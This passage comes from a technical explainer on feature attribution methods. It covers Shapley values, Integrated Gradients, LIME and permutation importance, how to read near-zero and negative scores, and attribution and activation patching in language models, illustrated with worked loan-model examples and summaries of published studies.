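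Even these scores are not causal effects, because the method observes the feature x instead of intervening on it. For example, glucose gets a positive score even though it is an effect of diabetes. Martin and Haufe report that an earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the scored feature as well and gives no importance to any feature that is only an effect of the outcome. Do-Shapley is therefore suited to choosing a treatment, while Martin and Haufe's method is suited to making a diagnosis.

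### How far to trust first place

Many explanations report only the order of the top features, so the gap between first and second place matters. Suppose the two highest sampled Shapley values for a prediction are 0.30 and 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.02. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer a test of whether the top feature would still be first with unlimited sampling. The test allows for the fact that the user picks out the winner only after seeing the scores. If the two leading features have equal standard errors and the others are well behind, it simplifies to

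p = 2 × [1 − Φ(gap / (√2 × standard error))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normal. In the example, the gap of 0.04 gives p = 0.16, which is too weak to confirm the order at the usual 5% level. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors, and the same gap would then give p = 0.005.

If the first place passes, the user can test the second against all the lower ones, and so on until a test fails. Repeating the ordinary test after each new batch of samples until it passes would produce too many false confirmations, so Goldwasser and Hooker provide a separate version for repeated testing.

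For global importance scores, *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each feature, such as "first to third". With high probability, the ranges are all correct at once. Goldwasser and Hooker object that the method must correct for comparing every pair of features, so it often fails to confirm real differences. It is still useful for reporting the whole ranking and not just the top.

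Uncertainty about the data can also affect how features rank. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) calculates the range of SHAP scores possible when the user knows the data distribution only from a sample. For one case in a housing dataset, median income and distance from the ocean were certain to be the top two features, but their order was uncertain with small samples. A sample of 6.4% of the data was enough to establish that distance from the ocean ranked first. Even with that sample, the order of the top three features remained uncertain for four other cases.

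None of these methods accounts for retraining, which can reverse even a wide and precisely measured gap. Caraker and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that gradient boosting can exaggerate the importance of one of two interchangeable features by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the factor is 5.3. (Their experiments fit better with a smaller factor.) The feature that the first tree happens to use gets the advantage, so another random seed can give it to the other feature. A large gap is therefore no evidence that the order will survive retraining, and a claim such as "income is the best predictor of repayment" still needs the comparison of retrained models described earlier.

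## Reading near-zero and negative scores

Low scores can also support important claims, such as that a model ignores age. But an age score of zero can have several other causes, and an auditor has to rule them out before drawing that conclusion.

The user should also check whether the score is close to zero only because of sampling error. A sampled Shapley value of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 could mean that the feature has a small positive effect, a small negative one or none. Taking more samples would settle which. The causes below apply even when the calculation is exact.

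### Causes of a near-zero score

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the feature | The lender's formula has no term for age | Vary the feature over its whole range for many different applicants. The output never changes. |
| The output is saturated | The gradient for an income of 3 | Vary the feature further. The output changes once income drops below 2. |
| The value equals the baseline | A debt of 1 compared with a baseline debt of 1 | Use another reasonable baseline. The score moves away from zero. |
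| Opposing effects cancel | A feature that adds 1 in one comparison and subtracts 1 in another | Look at the separate contributions before averaging. |
| A related feature took the credit | Two copies of the same income field | Score the two as a group, or retrain without the other feature. |
| The surrogate or the display removed it | A heatmap that shows only the strongest 10% of pixels | Read the raw scores, and check how well the surrogate fits. |

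Testing one applicant isn't enough to show that a model ignores a feature. In the loan model, changing the debt of an applicant with a guarantor never changes the score, but the model still uses debt for everyone else. If the user changes the feature for 300 randomly chosen applicants and the output never changes, they can be 95% confident that such a change would affect the output for fewer than 1% of similar applicants. The feature could still have a large effect for a rare group. For a linear model or a small decision tree, it is easier to read the formula or the tree directly.

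A feature can score near zero because the model learned to use a related feature instead, or because the attribution method assigned its contribution to the related feature. If a model has learned to use only one of two identical income fields, the other correctly gets a score of zero, although it predicts repayment just as well. Retraining without the field the model used would reveal this, because the new model would have to use the other one.

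The attribution method can also move credit away from a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model's output equals income and ignores rent. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.9. An applicant has income 0.45 and rent 1, so the output is 0.45. Under the conditional value function, learning the income first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.45. Learning the rent first raises it to 0.9, and learning the income then lowers it to 0.45. Income therefore adds 0.45 in one order and subtracts 0.45 in the other, which average to a score of 0. Rent gets the full 0.45. The interventional version instead gives 0.45 to income and 0 to rent.

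Occlusion can also give a score of zero to a feature that matters when another feature can substitute for it. If a model approves anyone who has either savings or a guarantor, removing either one from an applicant who has both doesn't change the decision, so both get zero. Removing them together would show that the decision depends on them.

A surrogate can miss a feature's effect because the surrogate's form is too simple. If the output is x² and LIME's altered copies are spread evenly around x = 0, the best straight line is flat and x gets a coefficient of zero. The line then explains none of the variation in the output, so a user who checks the fit will notice the problem. Many surrogates are also designed to drop features, through a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero or a limit on the number of features.

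Colour scales can have the same effect. If a scale with 256 colours runs from −5 to 5, each colour covers a band of scores about 0.04 wide. If one extreme pixel stretches the scale that far, scores of 0.01 and −0.01 look identical, even if thousands of pixels have such scores and matter together.

### When opposing effects cancel

Cancellation is easiest to see in a model with two features:

f(a, b) = a × (1 − 2b)

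The baseline is (a, b) = (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The model outputs 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 1). Adding a first raises the output by 1, and adding it after b lowers the output by 1, so the Shapley value of a is the average, 0. Adding b first changes the output by 0, and adding it after a changes the output by −2, so the Shapley value of b is −1, the whole change in the output from baseline to input.

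| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −1 |
| LIME, with all four combinations weighted equally | 0 | −1 |
| Occlusion | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | −1 | −2 |

Integrated Gradients averages the slope for a along the path. The slope falls steadily from 1 to −1, so its average is 0. LIME's fitted surrogate explains only half of the variance in the four outputs, a sign that it has missed something. The occlusion and gradient scores for a are not zero because these methods measure the effect of a only when b is present.

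The score of a is exactly zero only when the number in the formula is 2. If k replaces the 2, the score is 1 − k/2, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for any k from 1.8 to 2.2. Exact cancellation should therefore be rare in a trained network, but a user who treats small scores as zero could miss many near-cancellations.

*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of such a conflict. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but it may have less effect on the prediction if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. If an explanation gave both facts a score near zero, a doctor would not see this.

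They also built a small network that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Changing either input alone from 0 to 1 lowers the output to 0, and then changing the other restores it to 1. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and two versions of a similar method called DeepLIFT all gave both inputs a score of zero. These scores satisfy completeness because they sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is also zero.

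Dejl and colleagues propose reporting each feature's positive and negative effects as two separate numbers. In this network, their method CAFE gives each input +1 and −1. Its conflict sensitivity setting controls how much of the cancelled effects the scores include, so users have to report that setting. CAFE works only on neural networks, but the idea could also be applied to Shapley values. The software already computes the individual contributions, so for the feature a above it could report +0.5 from the orders in which a raised the output and −0.5 from those in which a lowered it.

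### Why zero does not mean unused

A model may use a feature that scores zero. People easily conclude otherwise by reversing the Dummy axiom, which requires a zero for any unused feature. Interventional Shapley values satisfy the axiom because an unused feature contributes 0 in every order. But a used feature's positive and negative contributions in different orders can also average to zero.

*Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values in general and distinguishes two meanings of "unimportant". A feature may add nothing when all the other features are available, or it may add nothing to any set of features. The loan applicant's debt is unimportant only in the first sense, since it changes nothing once the guarantor is known but lowers the score by 1 before that. Occlusion measures only the effect of adding debt last, which is 0, while the Shapley value averages its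 effect over every order in which the features can be added, which gives −0.5.

Averaging the absolute values of the contributions would prevent cancellation. For feature a above, this average is 1 instead of 0. An average of exactly 0 would mean that the feature changed nothing in any comparison the method made. Those comparisons cover only one input and one baseline, so the feature could still affect the model's output elsewhere.

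With the conditional value function, even the original statement fails for the model's features, as rent showed above. Shapley values give zero to any player who contributes nothing, but *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that this rule applies to the game and not to the model. Rent is not a null player in the conditional game, because knowing the rent changes the expected output. The paper therefore states a separate "functional null" axiom, which requires a zero for any feature that the model's function does not depend on. Interventional scores satisfy this axiom, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) uses this property to save computing time by skipping any feature that does not appear in the trees.

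If the calculation is exact, a non-zero interventional score therefore proves that the model uses the feature, but a score of zero does not prove, without further checks, that the model ignores it. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature can confirm its use from one applicant with a non-zero score, while scores of zero for a hundred applicants are only evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### The dispute over relevant features with zero scores

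Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue from cases like these that Shapley values are fundamentally unsuited to explaining models. They start from a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

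In the loan model, the applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor scores 2. Income and the guarantor together ensure this score whatever the debt, but neither does so alone. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so debt is irrelevant by this definition, although its Shapley value is −0.5.

The reverse can also happen. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a small decision tree with two features that can each be 0 or 1:

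| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 because x₁ = 1, and changing x₂ would make no difference, so only x₁ is relevant. The Shapley calculation starts from 0.75, the average output over all equally likely inputs. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning x₂ first raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and then learning x₁ lowers it to 1. The contributions of x₁, 0.25 and −0.25, average to a score of 0, while the irrelevant x₂ scores 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed continuous models with the same problem, so it does not come from the sudden jumps in a tree's output.

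To find out how common such mismatches are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible function of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. That left 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each. The last column below is calculated from their raw counts:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one affected input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
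| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The published percentages are higher than the shares counted by input, because they include a function if just one of its 16 inputs is affected. They also give every function equal weight, although most are arbitrary lists of answers that no one would train a model to reproduce, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features, so the problem is not limited to tiny examples.

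A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance and attribution measure different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees the output. Shapley values divide up the difference between the output and a reference, which in the example is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect a higher output than average, so it is reasonable to give x₂ some credit for that difference.

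*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers a narrower definition of relevance that counts only the sufficient sets with the fewest features. This would not remove the conflict, because any feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is still irrelevant under the narrower one. However, both definitions are about guaranteeing the output, so this is not an answer to someone who wants to measure the size of a feature's effect.

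The zero also depends on the value function. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0) instead of the average, the output rises by 1.5, and the scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability flawed, but *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same group, attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function, not to Shapley's formula.

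Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula but replace the value function with one that gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. In the decision tree, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the loan model, income and the guarantor each score 0.5 and debt scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant to the output.

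The new scores lose other information. They are never negative, so they don't show direction. They also give income and the guarantor equal scores, although losing all income would lower the applicant's score by 2 points and losing the guarantor would lower it by only 1. For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. A zero for debt still means only that this applicant's score does not depend on debt, and the model may use debt for other applicants.

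Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, their software for the new scores, on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation. The average overlap of 0 on the handwritten digits fits that conclusion, but the average was 0.84 on one small dataset of flowers. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the two tools measure different things.

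The criticism is convincing against reading a Shapley value of zero as "unimportant", but weaker against reporting the score as a share of a stated difference. A user who wants to know which inputs guarantee a decision should look for sufficient sets directly, which also avoids interpreting a score.

### What a negative score means

Negative scores have different meanings for different methods:

| Method | Meaning of a negative score |
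|---|---|
| Gradient | A small increase in the feature would lower the output. |
| Gradient times input | The feature's slope and its value have opposite signs. |
| Occlusion | The output is lower than it would be with the feature at its baseline value. |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | Moving the feature from its baseline to its present value lowered the output, on average over the path or the orders. |
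| LIME | Altered copies that kept the feature tended to have lower outputs than those that did not. |
| Permutation importance | The model made smaller errors after the feature's values were shuffled. |

For methods with a baseline, the sign can flip when the baseline changes, and LIME's sign can depend on its bandwidth.

The loan applicant's debt has an attribution of −0.5, but the guarantor cancels the effect of any debt, so an applicant who used savings to pay it off would still have a lender's score of 2. The −0.5 is the average of a drop of 1 without the guarantor and no change with one. Debt doesn't lower the lender's score by half a point in either case.

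The four-feature functions show the same problem with a positive sign. One of them outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and it would still be 0 if x₁ were 1. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.17, the largest in the example. The score is positive because knowing that x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely when the other features are unknown. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the sign does not show whether a feature had any part in the prediction.

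Different methods can also disagree on a score's sign even when they use the same baseline. Dejl and colleagues studied a network with one GELU unit. GELU is an activation function that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative values and rises steadily for positive ones. Their published scores match the function GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂), with a baseline of (1, 1) and an input of (2, 2). The value inside the brackets falls from −1 at the baseline to −2 at the input, and the output rises only from −0.16 to −0.05.

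| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −8.52 | 8.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | −5.66 | 5.77 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 2.28 | −2.32 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel, which approximates Shapley values | 24.56 | −24.44 |

Integrated Gradients keeps the value inside the brackets between −1 and −2, where raising it lowers the output, so x₁ gets a negative score. The Shapley calculation also considers raising x₁ alone, which lifts the value inside the brackets to 49 and the output by about 49. Raising x₁ after x₂ lowers the output by about 0.05, and the average of the two changes in output is 24.56. Dejl and colleagues consider the positive scores for x₂ from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients unreasonably high, since x₂ can never raise the output by more than 0.16 from the baseline. They object to RevealCancel because its score for x₁ shows only a fraction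 of the effect that x₁ could have on its own. Scores much larger than the total change in output indicate large effects that cancel, and a user should test the changes directly before relying on the signs of those scores.

Permutation importance doesn't measure whether a feature raises or lowers the output. A feature that strongly lowers the output can have a high positive importance, because the model relies on it to predict well. A negative importance usually means that the true importance is close to zero and the estimate fell below zero by chance.

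Repeating the shuffle removes only part of this chance variation. Suppose a model predicts βx, but the target y has nothing to do with x. Averaged over all possible shuffles of a test set, the rise in the mean squared error is

2 × β × covariance of x and y in the test set

The covariance is zero in the population, but in a small test set it is about as likely to be slightly negative as slightly positive. With β = 0.1, 100 rows and standard deviations of 1 for both x and y, the importance will typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. Averaging over more shuffles of the same rows converges to that number, not to zero. Resampling the rows or using new test data, as well as reshuffling, can show whether the sign is reliable.

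If the importance stays clearly negative, the feature is making the predictions worse on these data. This can happen when a relationship has reversed since training. If higher x went with higher y in the training data but now goes with lower y, the model still predicts higher y for higher x, and shuffling x reduces the error.

### Methods and displays that hide the sign

Some methods remove negative scores before anyone sees them:

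- Grad-CAM sets all negative values in its heatmap to zero. A region that counts against the class then looks the same as one that has no effect.
- Some rules for layer-wise relevance propagation pass back only the positive contributions at each layer. When the explained score is positive, no pixel can get a negative score, whatever it contributes.
- Many gradient maps, including Simonyan and colleagues', show absolute values.
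- Bar charts of average absolute SHAP scores show how large a feature's scores are but not whether they are positive or negative.

Software can also lose information when it combines a pixel's scores for its three colours. If a pixel scores +2 for red, −2 for green and 0 for blue, adding the scores gives 0, which suggests that the pixel doesn't matter. Adding their absolute values gives 4, which shows that the pixel matters but not that red and green have opposite effects.

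Someone who only wants to know where an image classifier is sensitive may prefer to drop the sign and use absolute values, since the sign of the score for a single pixel's brightness rarely means much to people. But a developer who wants to know why a beagle was mistaken for a foxhound needs the evidence against "beagle", which Grad-CAM's cut-off removes. It is best to save the signed scores before any cut-off and plot them on a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and equal ranges on both sides.

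### Averaging scores over a dataset

People often average local scores over a dataset to summarise how a model behaves. If they keep the signs, opposing effects cancel between cases, just as they can within one case. For a linear model with the dataset's average as the baseline, every feature has an average score of exactly zero, however large its weight. This is because a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and these differences add up to zero over the dataset.

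Averaging absolute scores avoids this problem but loses the direction. These four features all have the same average absolute score:

| Scores for four applicants | Average | Average absolute score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The standard bar chart would show four bars of equal length, even though one feature helps every applicant, one hurts every applicant, one helps half of them and hurts the rest, and one affects only a single applicant.

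In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined what the average absolute score leaves out in real data. They compared it with three other summaries: the range of a feature's scores, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often the feature is among the top three for an individual case.

One of their models used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute score and had a higher average than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

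Their other model predicted the risk of death from health data. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of scores, but only the white cell count still ranked highly after the highest and lowest 5% of scores were left out. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a substantial group of patients, while the red cell count's large range may come from a few outliers.

None of these summaries shows direction. A range of 2 could mean scores from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. To see the direction, the user has to plot the feature's scores against its values, or at least report the numbers of positive and negative scores.

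Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers with experience of such tools, and all ten used the average absolute score somewhere in their work. In a second study, seven of them described a model after seeing the standard ranking and again after seeing all four rankings. Five looked for features that the rankings placed differently, to learn more about the model or to start debugging it. One followed up an unexpected ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or wrongly entered data.

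The participants became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues regard this as a success, because the standard ranking had made people overconfident. But they did not measure whether the participants' descriptions became more accurate, and everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the change may have come from spending more time with the model. Several participants doubted they would have time to compare four rankings at work. It would be quicker to compare only two, by average absolute score and by range, and plot the features whose positions differ most.

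### From the score to a sentence

The loan examples below use the applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor, and an all-zero baseline.

| Observed score | What the user can say |
|---|---|
| Gradient, income: 0 | "A small change in this applicant's income would not change the score." |
| Occlusion, debt: 0 | "Removing the debt and changing nothing else would leave the score at 2." |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients: 0, with no further checks | "This feature's average contribution to the difference from the baseline is zero. It may still affect the output." |
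| Shapley value: 0, with contributions of +1 and −1 | "The feature raises the output in some comparisons and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel." |
| No change in the output when the feature varies over its full range for many applicants | "We found no applicant for whom the model's score depends on this feature." |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, debt: −0.5 | "Compared with having no income, debt or guarantor, debt lowers the score by 0.5 on average over the comparisons. While the guarantor remains, paying it off would not raise the score." |
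| LIME: negative | "Among the altered copies, those that kept this feature tended to have lower outputs." |
| Permutation importance: slightly negative, within its margin of error | "We found no evidence that this feature helps the model predict these data." |
| Permutation importance: clearly negative in repeated tests | "The model predicts these data better when we shuffle this feature." |
| Grad-CAM: a blank region | "The map shows no support for the class from this region. It cannot show whether the region counts against the class." |
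| Average absolute SHAP score: low | "This feature has small scores on average. It may still matter a great deal in a few cases." |

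## Reading attributions in language models

The loan model produces one score per applicant. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and each new token joins the input for the next one. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, y_T, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

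The question "Why did the model write this?" could be about one of these factors or all of them. The words already written could count as causes or as part of what needs explaining.

### Which output, and which tokens can get credit

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token before "noir" can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

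Nguyen measured how much this matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens were eligible for attribution by Integrated Gradients, the model's own words received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions) 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which has no content.

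Nguyen then held the model's own words fixed, so that they stayed in the input but could not receive credit. About half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The choice of explained score mattered about as much:

| Change | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Own words eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Token's raw score or its log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
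| Token's raw score or its probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, so both gradients give the same ranking. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely, which can change the ranking.

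Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the model's own words received credit. Suppose a summary contains a false claim, and most of the credit for it goes to the preceding words of the summary. A developer might conclude that the source document played no part and change how the model generates text. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the claim, the developer has to hold those preceding words fixed and attribute the claim only to the document.

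*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains a whole answer by attributing the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, a prompt token's score is then the sum of its scores for each answer token, so a prompt token that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely can score near zero. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids this by scoring the context separately for each answer token, but this produces many more numbers to read. Either way, a user who alters the prompt should re-score the original answer rather than let the model write a new one, because the attributions explain the original answer.

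An attribution can also explain the difference between two possible answers, which has the same advantages as it does for classifiers. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that explanations of why a model chose one token over another were easier to interpret than explanations of the chosen token alone.

Tools differ in how much of the output they explain and which text can receive credit, and they often leave these choices unstated. Nguyen classifies the software packages Inseq and Captum as typically explaining one token and letting the model's own words receive credit, and ContextCite as explaining the whole answer and crediting only sources in the context. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, a method that attributes every step to both the prompt and the earlier output. CAGE can therefore trace influence that reaches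 the final answer through the model's intermediate reasoning, which a method restricted to the prompt would leave out.

Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that older methods fall short because linear approximations miss much of what happens in text generation. Their score combines the influence between tokens across layers, a measure of curvature, and the information lost when a token is masked. They report that it beats existing methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotations. But a high score could come from any of the three parts, so its meaning is hard to state. Agreement with annotators shows that the score matches what people consider important, but the model may have used other tokens.

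### Tokens, sentences and documents

The user also has to choose what unit to score, such as a token, a sentence or a whole article. Suppose a search tool gives the model two news articles with the same date, and the model repeats that date. Occlusion gives each article a score of zero because the other still supplies the date, just as it did with savings and a guarantor when either was enough. The user can avoid this by scoring the two articles as one unit. The sum of a sentence's token scores can also differ from the score for removing the whole sentence, for the same reason as with groups of features.

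Leaving tokens out of the ranking changes the shares of the remaining tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise. If Nguyen had excluded the formatting tokens, the share of the model's own words would have risen from 29% to 45%, and the question's share from 25% to 39%, without any change in the model or the method.

### No natural "absent" token

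Few language models have a token that means "no word here", so papers use different substitutes as the baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the padding token, a filler that evens out the length of texts, for both occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Nguyen replaces each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with a vector of zeros. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that write from left to right never learn to treat either substitute as missing information, so their outputs at these baselines are extrapolations.

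That paper studies a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked positions anywhere in a text. The mask token is a better baseline for such a model, because the model learned during training to treat that token as "no information at this position". The paper's claim that the model was trained on every state along the Integrated Gradients path seems too strong, because only the two ends of the path are real embeddings. As Nguyen points out, the points in between correspond to no token.

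Scaling attribution scores can hide how much the model's output changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides each score by the sum of all absolute scores for that input. Scores of 4 and −2 become 0.67 and −0.33, and so do scores of 0.04 and −0.02. Scaling preserves the scores' signs and order, but a report of scaled scores should also give the total change in the output.

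### When completeness fails

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router switches experts and the output jumps, as it does in a decision tree. The attributions then no longer add up to the change in output. On 60 questions, the median gap between their sum and that change was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

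When Nguyen kept the experts that the router had chosen for the real input, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. But the attributions then describe a model with fixed routing, so a token that matters mainly because it changes the choice of experts may get too small a score. Some of the disagreement in the table above could also be numerical error of this kind.

The rankings were still useful, since removing the top-ranked tokens did more damage than removing random ones for 91% of the answer tokens that Nguyen tested. The completeness gap correlated only weakly with ranking quality (−0.26). These results come from short answers and one attribution method, and the model's own words might receive an even larger share of the attribution in long answers.

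### Copying activations between two runs

Researchers also attribute outputs to components inside the network. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its token scores, or logits, from the final total. Sarpong and Commey's survey leaves out attribution to internal components, but attribution scores for components depend on a comparison just as those for inputs do.

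Activation patching measures a component's effect by copying its activation (the numbers it outputs) from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and let the explained output be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". In an invented example, this difference is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one. The user runs the altered prompt again but overwrites one attention head's activation with its value from the original run, and the difference rises to 1. The head's effect is

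(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

Copying this head's activation restores half of the difference between the two prompts. The effects of separate components need not add up to 1, so the head does not necessarily account for half of the computation. A late component can restore the whole difference on its own because its activation already contains the results of earlier components.

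Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation:

estimated change = (original activation − altered activation) × slope of the output at the altered run

If the head's activation is 3 in the original run and 1 in the altered run, and the slope is 1, the estimate is 2, but the true value is 3. If the output is flat at the altered run, the estimate is 0. The user should therefore confirm important results, and suspicious zeros, with actual patching.

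### The altered prompt is the baseline

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the next word should be a city may have the same activation in both runs of the Eiffel Tower example, so copying that activation changes nothing. The debt's effect was zero for the same reason when the applicant and the baseline owed the same amount.

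Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the altered prompt determines which components patching locates. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching with an Italian version locates the components that represent the language, while patching with "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark and recall facts about it. They advise testing several altered prompts, starting with small changes to narrow down what each component does.

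The direction of copying matters too. Copying original activations into the altered run is known as denoising, and copying altered activations into the original run as noising. Suppose the behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and the output is always either 4 or −2:

| How the components work | Denoise one of them | Noise one of them |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | Stays at −2, nothing restored | Falls from 4 to −2, everything lost |
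| Either A or B is enough | Rises from −2 to 4, everything restored | Stays at 4, nothing lost |

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. A Shapley value would give each component half of the effect in both rows and so hide the difference between the rows.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output after denoising to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. The top row is a counterexample, because component A contains relevant information but the output can't change until B is also restored.

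### Corruption and metric as hyperparameters

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to create the altered run. One replaces key tokens with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to their embeddings. Earlier research had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in those layers with noise, but hardly any peak with token replacement. The peak with noise was two to five times as high.

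They also studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Researchers had already found a set of attention heads responsible for this, including three "name movers" that copy the name they attend to into the output. In normal sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. The noise therefore disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information.

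This makes noise risky, much like unrealistic inputs in a Shapley calculation. Token replacement keeps both prompts realistic, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it where suitable replacements exist. But the results also depend on which tokens are replaced. They found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost all variants of the method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

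The two texts should also line up word by word. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies patching to reward models, which score the quality of responses, using a preferred and a rejected response as the two texts. If the responses differ in length, it copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends, so an activation can end up at the position of an unrelated word.

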